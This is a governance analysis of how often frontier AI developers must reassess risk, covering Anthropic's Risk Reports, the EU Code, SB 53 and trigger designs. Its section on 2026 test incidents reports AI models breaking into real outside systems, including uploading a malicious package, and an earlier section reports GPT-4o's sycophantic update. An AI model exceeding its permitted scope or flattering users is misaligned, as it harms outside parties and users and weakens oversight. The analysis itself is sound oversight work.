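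At the pace METR reported in November 2026, time horizons grow about as much over the six-month interval as METR's original trend implied for a whole year. The case for careful testing is as good as it was in 2024, but each month of delay now matters more because AI capabilities grow further in that time.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, which the company must publish every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which covers one model at launch, a Risk Report covers the company's activities as a whole, including its safeguards and some models that only its employees use. It ends with a judgment of whether the benefits justify the risks. It is the closest equivalent to an ORSA at an AI developer. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each report, then share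 it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

Version 3.4 of the policy, effective 8 July 2026, added a coverage date, which may be no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic says this spares its staff from adding very recent developments at short notice. A report may include newer information, but Anthropic does not promise that this information is complete. If reports appear every six months with a one-month lag, the information in the latest report is one month old at publication and seven months old when the next report is due. Over those seven months, time horizons would grow about 3.9-fold, compared with 3.2-fold over six months without the lag.

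The dates so far show how the schedule and the triggers have worked together.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Reason for its timing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | The model's launch five days earlier |
| February | First Risk Report | The new schedule |
| 7 April | Alignment Risk Update on Claude Mythos Preview | The model's release to selected organizations |
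| 14 August | Second Risk Report | The schedule |
| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | The model's launch |

Anthropic wrote the sabotage report because it had promised, alongside the previous model, to write one for every later model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the new schedule. It focused on Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, and rated the risk of sabotage by AI models as very low but not negligible. If this first report came out on the day the policy took effect, the second followed 171 days later, ten days before the six-month limit.

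Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also used the full 30-day lag. It was published on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic launched Opus 5 between the two dates, on 24 July, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes. thezvi writes that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems rather long. That is a fair complaint, though insurance regulators usually work with older figures.

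In the second report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report also disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its filters against bioweapons questions were off, as The Next Web reported. Neither of the policy's triggers for an extra report would have covered this, because both concern new models. Under the policy, changes in safeguards generally wait for the next scheduled report, which is how this one was disclosed.

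Outside review adds more time. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of that section of the August report, came out on 20 October, 97 days after the coverage date. By then Anthropic had launched five more models for general use. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. For a full external review, the policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report. It requires such a review when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or when a report covers models capable of automating AI research and the public version omits important information. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI considers the reports valuable for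 transparency but notes that they still rest largely on what the company says about itself.

### Off-cycle updates

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model in two cases. The first is when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than the models already analyzed, either from misalignment or from automating AI research. In the second case, it must publish within 30 days of its own determination, as in the Federal Reserve's capital plan rule.

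Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview is an off-cycle report dated 7 April, the day the company announced the model. Without it, readers would have waited until August for a separate report on the misalignment risks of a much more capable model. Its timing is disputed, and *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed its own trigger. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected several passages, including one that implied testers had attacked its whole monitoring system when they had attacked one key component. Having to finish a report by launch day leaves less time to catch such mistakes.

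Anthropic published no separate update when it later launched Opus 5.5. Its September *System Card* (2026) for the model reports new tests but keeps the overall misalignment rating from the August Risk Report, whose coverage date was 69 days before the launch. Reusing the rating is reasonable if Opus 5.5 is only slightly more capable than the models in that report. For AI research, however, the system card compares Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched after the report came out, and places it at or slightly above that model. The risk is that several modest increases in capability add up. Because every system card can count as a public analysis, the model used for comparison also changes with each launch. The scheduled report is then the main protection against gradual change, as it is in insurance.

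Anthropic has revised the policy more often than any of the laws require. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about five weeks apart on average. At that pace, a yearly review requirement would have had no effect. Frequent revision lets a company fix unclear rules quickly, but it also lets the company change a deadline shortly before it applies. Anthropic introduced the 30-day coverage rule one week before the coverage date of its August report. It publishes each change with an explanation and maintains a separate framework for complying with laws such as SB 53.

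### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and intervals measured in compute

Other developers have also tried setting the interval between evaluations by progress instead of time. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. Both companies have since rewritten those policies, but the idea remains useful because a compute interval shortens automatically when progress speeds up.

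If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it takes 12 × ln *k* / ln *g* months to grow by a factor of *k*. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic uses ninefold and 81-fold yearly growth as examples of normal progress and progress at twice that rate, respectively.

| Growth that prompts new tests | Interval at 9-fold yearly growth | Interval at 81-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
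| 4-fold (Anthropic, 2023) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6-fold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

A calendar rule would have to be rewritten to do the same. But outsiders cannot easily check effective compute, since it depends on confidential training methods, whereas anyone can see whether six months have passed. A trigger based on effective compute also misses changes that need no extra training, such as giving an existing model new tools. That is presumably why Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added a time limit for improvements made after the main training.

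OpenAI and Google have both signed the EU Code, so regardless of their own policies, they have accepted the same yearly Framework assessment and six-monthly Model Report updates as Anthropic. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires them to publish anything like a Risk Report, which covers the whole company and is published whether or not there has been a launch.

### Models that stay inside the company

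Most of the public rules take effect when a model reaches customers, so they work less well if a developer keeps its best model to itself. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios reported that the company had no plan to release Model 2, although it appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. While Model 2 stays internal, Anthropic does not have to send the AI Office a Model Report on it or publish a transparency report under SB 53. California's confidential summaries do cover internal use, and Anthropic's own policy led it to describe the model publicly.

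This gap became more important on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). During a pause, a rule that depends on launches produces few new reports, even if the company's internal models keep improving. Duties with a schedule or an internal trigger continue: California's summaries, the Risk Reports and the 30-day rule for riskier internal models. Anthropic also has less use for one exception to the EU's six-month update, because it cannot easily claim that a more capable model will reach the market within a month.

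Suppose a developer subject to all of these rules starts using a new model internally on 4 January 2027. On 1 February it determines that the model poses significantly greater misalignment risks than any model it has publicly analyzed, and on 1 April it gives business customers in California and Europe access. Under a policy like Anthropic's, it would have to publish an analysis by 3 March. It would also have to send California a confidential summary by 31 March, if it reports at the end of each quarter, and publish a transparency report by 1 April. It would have to give the AI Office at least an interim Model Report when European customers got access, and the full version by about 22 April. If the developer never released the model, only the first two documents would be due.

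### The rules side by side

The last column of the table gives the longest delay that each rule permits after its trigger, where the rule sets one.

| Rule | Periodic duty | Trigger | Longest permitted delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Framework | Assessment every 12 months | Grounds to think the Framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it | No number of days for the assessment; 5 business days to deliver a confirmed update |
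| EU Code, Model Report | Update every 6 months for the most capable models, with three exceptions | A launch or deliberate change | None for the assessment; 15 business days for the full report if an interim one arrives at once |
| EU Code, Model Report | The same | An incident or other development that undermines the case for accepting the risks | "A reasonable amount of time", then 5 business days for delivery, or up to 15 more with an interim report |
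| EU Code, incidents | Report every 4 weeks until resolved | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days for the first report; 60 days after resolution for the last |
| SB 53, framework | Review every year | A material change to the framework | 30 days to publish it |
| SB 53, models | None | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | None |
| SB 53, internal use | Summary every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule | None | Until the next scheduled summary |
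| SB 53, incidents | None for developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Review of the framework every year | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, with a coverage date at most 30 days old | Public deployment of a significantly more capable model | None |
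| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | The same | A determination that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | 30 days |

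## What counts as a significant change in an AI model

Many triggers in the laws and policies for AI developers apply only if a change is material, so someone has to decide whether it is large enough to count. The EU Code and SB 53 set deadlines of days or weeks, but some of those deadlines never start if the developer decides that nothing material has happened.

Insurers have the same difficulty, but they can express most changes in money. A loss of $150 million means the same thing to an insurer, its auditor and its supervisor. AI developers and their supervisors have no common unit. A rule can define a significant change by the computation that went into a model, the model's test scores, a named event such as a release, or someone's judgment that the risk has changed.

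### Four ways to define a change

Training compute gives the earliest warning, because a developer knows how much it plans to use before it knows what the model can do. But a compute trigger misses improvements that take little training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, notes that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A model can also improve if its developer lets it work longer on each answer. The developer has exact compute figures, and a supervisor could check them against records of chip use, but the public can only estimate them. A fixed threshold also goes out of date. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments replaced that power with yearly recommendations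 to the legislature.

A capability score measures what a model can do, so it can reflect an improvement whatever the cause. It misses changes that the tests don't cover and abilities that the testers fail to bring out. OpenAI treats any one-time test of a frontier model as a lower bound on its capability, because people keep finding better ways to use models. Outsiders with access to a model can repeat a test, which makes scores easier to check than compute. However, the developer usually chooses the tests and may change them between models.

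A trigger based on named events, such as a release, a new tool or an incident, takes the least judgment to apply. Anyone can verify a public launch, although usually only insiders know when employees started using a model. But a list of events treats large and trivial changes alike, so a cheaper version of an old model counts as much as a major advance. It also leaves out any event the rule's writers did not anticipate.

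A rule can instead require a reassessment whenever the risk has changed materially. Such a rule can apply to any kind of change, including kinds nobody has seen before, but only if the developer notices the change and is willing to call it material. A supervisor can check that judgment only if the developer has to write down its reasons, and usually only afterwards.

### The EU Code's examples

Measure 7.6 of the EU Code, the rule on updating a Model Report, combines a general judgment with examples. Samwald and colleagues list five examples of "reasonable grounds" for an update:

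- a condition that the company itself named in the Model Report has come about;
- the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances (what it can reach and use) have changed materially or will do so;
- the ways people use the model, or the systems they have built it into, have changed materially or will do so;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
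- new developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because testing methods have improved a great deal.

The list does not define how large a change must be, since three of the five examples use the word "materially". The "reasonable grounds" standard helps, because a company that ignored obvious evidence probably could not defend itself by saying it had never drawn the conclusion.

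The most precise conditions are the ones the company names itself. Each Model Report must describe the foreseeable circumstances in which the case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. Suppose a developer accepts a model's cybersecurity risk because the model has never broken into a well-defended network in tests. The developer could list an outside tester getting the model to break into one as a condition. If a tester succeeds in March, the developer has to update the report without any debate over whether the change is material. This works like an insurer's preset trigger, and the AI Office can object to a vague condition as soon as it reads the report.

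Companies can also narrow the Code's wording when they write their own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary of how it follows the Code. Under the Code, a company can skip the six-month update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed". OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not *materially* changed, and its exception does not mention propensities or affordances. A model that behaved worse but was no more capable would therefore qualify for OpenAI's exception.

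The problem comes partly from the "and/or" in the Code, which, read literally, could excuse a company if only one of the three had stayed the same. That reading would defeat the rule's purpose, and the Code's introduction calls for interpretation by purpose. OpenAI's full framework, which goes to the AI Office, may also be closer to the Code than the public summary is.

### The "similarly safe or safer" test

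Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a company can skip the six-month update and outside evaluation, among other duties, if it shows that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The company applies this test separately to each systemic risk.

The reference model must either predate the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed a full assessment with an acceptable result, in which case the AI Office must also have its Model Report. The company must know the reference model in detail, so in practice it will usually choose one of its own. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

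- the company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant, up-to-date benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error;
- no known difference in its design, behavior, tools or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

The company may ignore small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk, but it must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

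This test is stricter than one based on a single score or a general judgment, because one higher benchmark result can be enough to fail it. But if nobody has tested for a new kind of behavior, the difference is not "known" and the model can still pass. If a reference model loses its status, the Code also allows six months to find a replacement or complete the skipped work. No Anthropic model remained the company's best public model for that long in 2026.

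### SB 53 does not define "substantially modified"

SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report for "substantially modified" models as well as new ones. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines twelve terms, including "deploy", "frontier model" and "property", but leaves the definition of "substantially modified" to each large developer's published framework. Frontier developers with $500 million or less in yearly revenue must also report on substantially modified models, but they do not have to publish a framework, so they need no written definition of the term.

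OpenAI's governance framework does not give a test for the phrase either. The nearest passage describes light evaluations that OpenAI may run when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. OpenAI could answer that the Preparedness Framework fills the gap, since the company considers the two documents together to describe its practices. But a reader will not find a clear answer to whether a particular update requires a new California report.

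The commentary *More on SB 53* also raises the question of whose modifications count. The rule plainly applies when the original developer changes a model. It is less clear what happens when an unaffiliated company changes one, for example by retraining a model whose weights anyone can download.

### GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

Two OpenAI releases in April 2025 show how much can depend on how the company classifies a release. On 25 April OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, and it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

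In early May OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The company had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. It promised to treat such behavior problems as reasons to block future launches.

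A trigger based on compute or a general ability score would almost certainly have missed this update, because it changed the model's propensities. A rule that treated every update as an event would have required an assessment, but OpenAI did test the update, and more of the same tests would not have helped. The testers' unease was the best evidence available, and a judgment-based rule would have worked only if the company had given that unease more weight. A reassessment due a month after launch would have come too late, since the harmful version was gone within days.

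OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without the usual system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May, it argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3, OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

Whether GPT-4.1 was a significant change depends on the model used for comparison. It scored about 55 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, compared with 33 percent for GPT-4o. But o3, which launched two days after GPT-4.1, scored about 69 percent. OpenAI's argument is reasonable but limited, and the EU's "similarly safe or safer" test uses the same logic. However, a company using the EU test must justify the comparison for each systemic risk in its Model Report, while OpenAI gave the public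 only a short explanation.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework the day after it released GPT-4.1. The revised version applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, and gives o1 and o3 as examples. It also covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Read literally, that wording excludes increases the company expected. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework applies.

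SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, would have given OpenAI less freedom to decide whether GPT-4.1 was subject to reporting. The law defines a frontier model by its training compute, so a developer cannot avoid the reporting duty by calling a model something else. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training compute, so outsiders could not have checked whether the law applied.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

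OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level in its policy at which a model could remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The last three rows of the table come from Irregular, an outside security company.

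| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% | +3 |
| Complete attacks on a simulated network | 53% | 80% | +27 |
| Network attacks (Irregular) | 68% | 86% | +18 |
| Finding software vulnerabilities (Irregular) | 75% | 72% | −3 |
| Evading detection (Irregular) | 52% | 53% | +1 |

The two models did equally well on a further set of hacking puzzles. A trigger set at 10 points would fire on two of the five tests in the table. The same trigger applied to the average would not fire, because the average rises by only about 9 points. Under the "similarly safe or safer" test, the 27-point gain would almost certainly rule out GPT-5.2-Codex as a reference model.

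The choice of comparison model also matters. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model OpenAI had already released, scored 100 percent on Irregular's network attack tests and 80 percent on its tests of finding vulnerabilities, beating GPT-5.3-Codex on both. Irregular ran the older models with different software, so the scores are not perfectly comparable.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level, but it applied the cybersecurity safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule this out. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the High rating had also activated a second set of safeguards, against misalignment, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. SB 53, a California law, requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so the group considered the release a violation. Nolan (2026),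 in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

The Preparedness Framework's wording gives each side some support. The safeguards column in its table of risks requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment of any model with High cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project has the better argument from that column alone, because it contains no condition about autonomy. The neighboring column explains that the danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's reading fits the stated reason for the requirement. OpenAI called the wording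 ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, thought the text was not ambiguous.

Evidence about the model's autonomy was also mixed. According to the system card, its performance in simulated attacks suggested improved long-horizon autonomy, but it solved none of the challenges in another of Irregular's tests, which involved planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI told Nolan that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. OpenAI therefore applied safeguards for cybersecurity because it could not rule out the capability, but left them out for autonomy because the model had not demonstrated the capability. A definition of significant change also needs a default for when tests are inconclusive.

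California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about compliance with a framework but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so unclear wording can protect a developer from that charge. The exemption does not cover the separate duty to comply. The argument may matter less for later models, because the document that applies under SB 53 is now OpenAI's governance framework, which does not repeat the disputed requirement.

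### Intrusions during tests in 2026

An assessment can also become wrong while the model stays the same. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

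In one respect the models did what the testers had asked, which was to attack targets they had been told were simulated. Anthropic still judged their behavior misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Other companies had similar incidents. Meta confirmed one, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and Google confirmed that its models had entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

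The intrusions were important evidence even though they did not change the models' training compute or test scores. They weakened any assessment that relied on a model staying inside its test environment or recognizing when a target was real. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating in August.

Under the EU Code, these events could count as incidents or near misses, and as evidence that earlier tests were misleading. Because the Code also covers similar models, Anthropic's incidents could give Google grounds to reconsider its own assessments, and vice versa. SB 53 does not require a new transparency report here, since the developer has not deployed or modified anything. The incidents probably do not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident either, unless they caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, or the model deceived its developer.

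The table shows whether each type of definition would have identified the change in the four cases.

| Case | Training compute | Capability score | Named event | Company's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Yes, if every update counts | No |
| GPT-4.1 | Unknown | Yes compared with GPT-4o, no compared with o3 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Unknown | On some tests | Yes | Yes for cybersecurity, no for autonomy |
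| Intrusions during tests | No | No | Yes, if incidents in tests count | Yes |

Named events work best here, but only if the list is broad, which means it would also catch many trivial updates. That is tolerable if each listed event first triggers a quick check and the developer has to record why it did or did not go further.

### How small updates add up

Even a precise threshold can fail if the developer applies it to each update separately. Suppose a rule requires a full reassessment when a model's score on some test rises by more than 10 percent. The developer releases five updates that each raise the score by 8 percent. None reaches the threshold, but together they raise the score by about 47 percent (1.08^5 ≈ 1.469).

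Comparing each update with the last fully assessed version solves this. The table starts with a fully assessed model that scores 100.

| Update | Score | Increase over the last version | Increase over the last fully assessed version | Full reassessment under the second method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108.0 | 8% | 8% | No |
| 2 | 116.6 | 8% | 16.6% | Yes |
| 3 | 126.0 | 8% | 8% | No |
| 4 | 136.0 | 8% | 16.6% | Yes |
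| 5 | 146.9 | 8% | 8% | No |

The developer now carries out two full reassessments instead of none. If it completes each one before releasing the update, no version on the market is more than 10 percent above the last one it fully assessed. Smaller updates require reassessment less often. With increases of 2 percent, the fifth update would be the first to require one, because 1.02^5 is about 1.104.

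At the pace METR reported in November 2026, time horizons grow by 8 percent in about 12 days, so five such increases would take about two months.

Some rules count changes cumulatively. The Federal Reserve, for example, has banks compare their condition with their last capital plan. SB 53 adds the computation used in later training to that of the original training run. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then makes four updates of 3 × 10^24 each, the total reaches 1.02 × 10^26, and the fourth update brings the model under the law. The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test also limits gradual change, because a newer reference model must have completed a full assessment. A model that skipped parts of that assessment probably cannot serve as the reference for the next one.

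A fixed level of capability also keeps small improvements from adding up unnoticed, because it applies whether a model reaches it in one step or several. In 2025 OpenAI judged GPT-5-Codex stronger in cybersecurity than its predecessors but still below High, and later reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to meet all the test thresholds. The weakness of this approach is that large changes below the fixed level do not count as significant.

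Gradual change can still fail to trigger an off-cycle update from Anthropic, because each new system card can raise the baseline for the next comparison. Anthropic could fix this by always comparing new models with those in its latest Risk Report.

To make such comparisons, a developer has to keep the last fully assessed model available for testing. When OpenAI added new scenarios to its simulated network attacks for GPT-5.3-Codex, it also tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, on them. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80 percent of all the scenarios, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex and 60 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The gain was therefore 27 points over the previous version, but only 20 points over the one before that.

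## Arguments for and against relying on a yearly cycle

An event-driven trigger fails if nobody notices the change that should set it off. A yearly assessment happens whether or not anyone notices a change, but by then an AI developer may have replaced its best model several times.

### The argument against a yearly assessment

The argument has three premises:

1. An assessment describes the firm on its coverage date.
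2. A frontier AI developer's risks can change materially within months.
3. The developer and its supervisor make decisions during the year that depend on the current risks.

If all three are true, a yearly assessment cannot guide those decisions on its own.

An assessment can include a forecast, so the premise about the coverage date is not quite right. Under Anthropic's scaling policy of May 2025, since replaced, staff were to estimate the likelihood that further training and better ways of drawing out a model's abilities would improve its test results before the next full round of tests. But the policy described these estimates as informal and forecasting as an open research question.

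A developer can also allow a margin for error. Anthropic's early tests understated what its models could do, but in a discussion titled *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's alignment stress-testing team argued that the conclusions still held because the models were far below the danger thresholds. A wide margin keeps an assessment usable for longer, but it shrinks as models improve. Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, and the developer's best model has a horizon of 10 hours when it is assessed. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the developer's models would reach 40 hours after two doublings, or a little over seven months. At a six-monthly assessment, the margin would be nearly gone. A yearly assessment would come almost five months after the threshold was crossed, which would be too late unless the previous assessment had forecast the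 progress correctly.

There is stronger evidence that capabilities are changing than that risks are, since better safeguards can offset greater capabilities. But Anthropic did raise its own rating of misalignment risk between its February and August 2026 reports. The argument also holds if some years are quiet, because a developer that sets its schedule in January cannot know whether the year will be one of them.

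Some decisions need more current information than others. A board can use figures from last December to set next year's security budget, but not to decide on next week's launch. Developers test a model before they launch it, so they rarely depend on a yearly assessment for that decision. A supervisor depends more on the yearly assessment, because it usually has no tests of its own to consult when it decides which developer to question.

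The argument is therefore sound, but it shows only that a yearly assessment is insufficient for decisions about particular models. It leaves open whether a yearly assessment is useful for anything else. The EU Code and SB 53 are consistent with this conclusion, since they attach yearly duties to the developer's framework rather than to each model.

### What a reviewer can judge once a year

The best defense of a yearly cycle is that a company changes more slowly than its models. A reviewer can ask once a year whether the company has enough security staff, whether its risk officers can stop a launch, and whether employees report problems without fear. Bank examiners similarly rate a bank's management alongside its capital and loans.

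Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's current policy, describes how slow this work can be in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic wanted to stop users from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build filters into the company's live systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff handled customers' complaints and requests for exemptions, and made sure partners who sell access to the models ran the same filters. Safeguards that involve so many departments take a long time to build, and most of what is built stays in place when the next model launches.

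Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to review and reapprove its safeguards at least annually after first approving them. In the policy, the company also expected security work to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees, a figure that a reviewer could sensibly check once a year.

But an organization can become inadequate without changing. Defenses that keep out criminals may be too weak once a model is valuable enough for a government to try to steal it. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching that level of capability within two years. He saw no plausible way to build strong enough defenses in that time without a pause in development or a comparable slowdown. A yearly reviewer could find the security team as competent as before and miss that its task had become much harder. Organizations can also change abruptly, for instance when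 a company moves half its safety staff to product work. The reply therefore supports a yearly review of how the company is run, but the reviewer has to judge whether the organization is adequate for the models it has now and expects to have soon.

### The argument against triggers alone

Event-driven triggers alone depend on the company to notice a change and judge it material, even when the company wants to launch a product that week. Gradual change may never set off a trigger.

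Commercial pressure is hard to observe from outside, but Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressure" under the old policy. He was discussing safeguards that he thought the company could not build in time. If a finding would force a company to stop work for years, its staff have a strong reason to interpret ambiguous evidence against that finding. A trigger that leads only to a new report creates much less of this pressure than one that leads to a pause.

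The evidence about self-judgment is firmer for banks. Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2020), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, studied unexpected inspections of Italian banks chosen almost at random. After an inspection, banks were more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing, meaning the borrower was not paying as agreed. The inspectors looked at loans the banks already held, so the banks could presumably have recognized the bad ones earlier. Passalacqua and colleagues conclude that banks tend to misreport their losses unless someone audits them.

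Even a time limit can depend on someone checking whether it has passed. Anthropic's 2024 policy required staff to check "routinely" whether six months had passed since the last full assessment, and to carry out a new one if so. A critic quoted in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that this was weaker than promising an assessment at least every six months. The critic was right about the wording, since "routinely" sets no maximum interval between checks.

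Defenders of triggers can reply that a list of named events leaves less to the company's judgment, and that outsiders can check the judgments that remain. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) found that automated checks by Brazil's bank supervisor led banks to reveal inconsistencies in their risk reporting. Such checks are easy to repeat, but they need data in a standard form, which Brazilian banks already file and AI developers mostly do not. The reply therefore only partly answers the argument against triggers.

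### Measuring a quantity that moves at random

Control engineers face a simpler version of the same choice when they decide when to measure a machine. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, compared measuring at fixed intervals with measuring only after a quantity had moved a set distance. They found that the event-based method was much more accurate for the same average number of measurements.

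In their basic model, the quantity follows a Wiener process, which means its movements are random and have no trend, and the variance of its position grows in proportion to time. For risk assessment, *x* can be the gap between a developer's actual risk and the risk in its latest assessment, measured in units that make the variance of the gap grow by 1 each month. A new assessment resets *x* to zero.

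If a developer assesses every *h* months, the variance of the gap rises from 0 to *h* and then drops back to 0 at each assessment, so it averages *h*/2, or 6 for a yearly schedule. With a trigger, the developer reassesses whenever the gap reaches a limit *d* in either direction. This takes *d*² months on average, so a limit of about 3.5 produces an average of one assessment a year. Between assessments the gap is most often near zero and never exceeds *d*, and its variance is *d*²/6, or 2.

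| Method | Assessments per year, on average | Average variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every 12 months | 1 | 6 |
| Every 4 months | 3 | 2 |
| When the gap reaches 3.5, with constant observation | 1 | 2 |
| The same limit, checked monthly | Less than 1 | About 2.8 |
| The same limit, checked quarterly | Less than 1 | About 4 |

A fixed schedule therefore needs three times as many assessments to be as accurate. Åström and Bernhardsson also give a larger figure, 4.7, for the event-based method against a conventional controller that applies a steady correction between measurements. The threefold figure is a closer match for an assessment that brings its readers fully up to date.

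The difficulty is that the developer must watch the gap constantly to know when it reaches the limit. The last two rows of the table use the paper's approximation for frequent but not constant checks, which becomes less accurate as the checks become rarer. A factory sensor can check thousands of times a second at almost no cost, but an AI developer may have to do much of the work of an assessment to find out how far the risk has moved.

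The model also leaves out any trend, and AI capabilities have a strong one. If the gap grew at a steady rate, it would reach the limit at regular intervals, so the trigger would produce the same dates as a calendar. Triggers help with irregular changes, such as a sudden jump in ability or an incident. For the predictable part of AI progress, a short enough fixed interval works as well and requires no monitoring.

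A second model in the paper covers unstable systems, in which deviations grow faster as they get larger. Event-based measurement has a greater advantage in these systems, especially if the fixed intervals are long. This could matter if developers use their models to speed up the research that produces the next ones.

Later work has both strengthened and limited the result. *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* extends it to noisy measurements and proves that, for a single quantity of this kind, no other event-triggered method with the same average rate does better. But in *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system*, Meister, Aurzada and colleagues (2023) studied a group of agents that drift at random and try to stay together. Each agent watches only its own position and sends a message when it has moved too far. Beyond a certain number of agents,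 fixed timing worked better than this method, even though every message arrived instantly.

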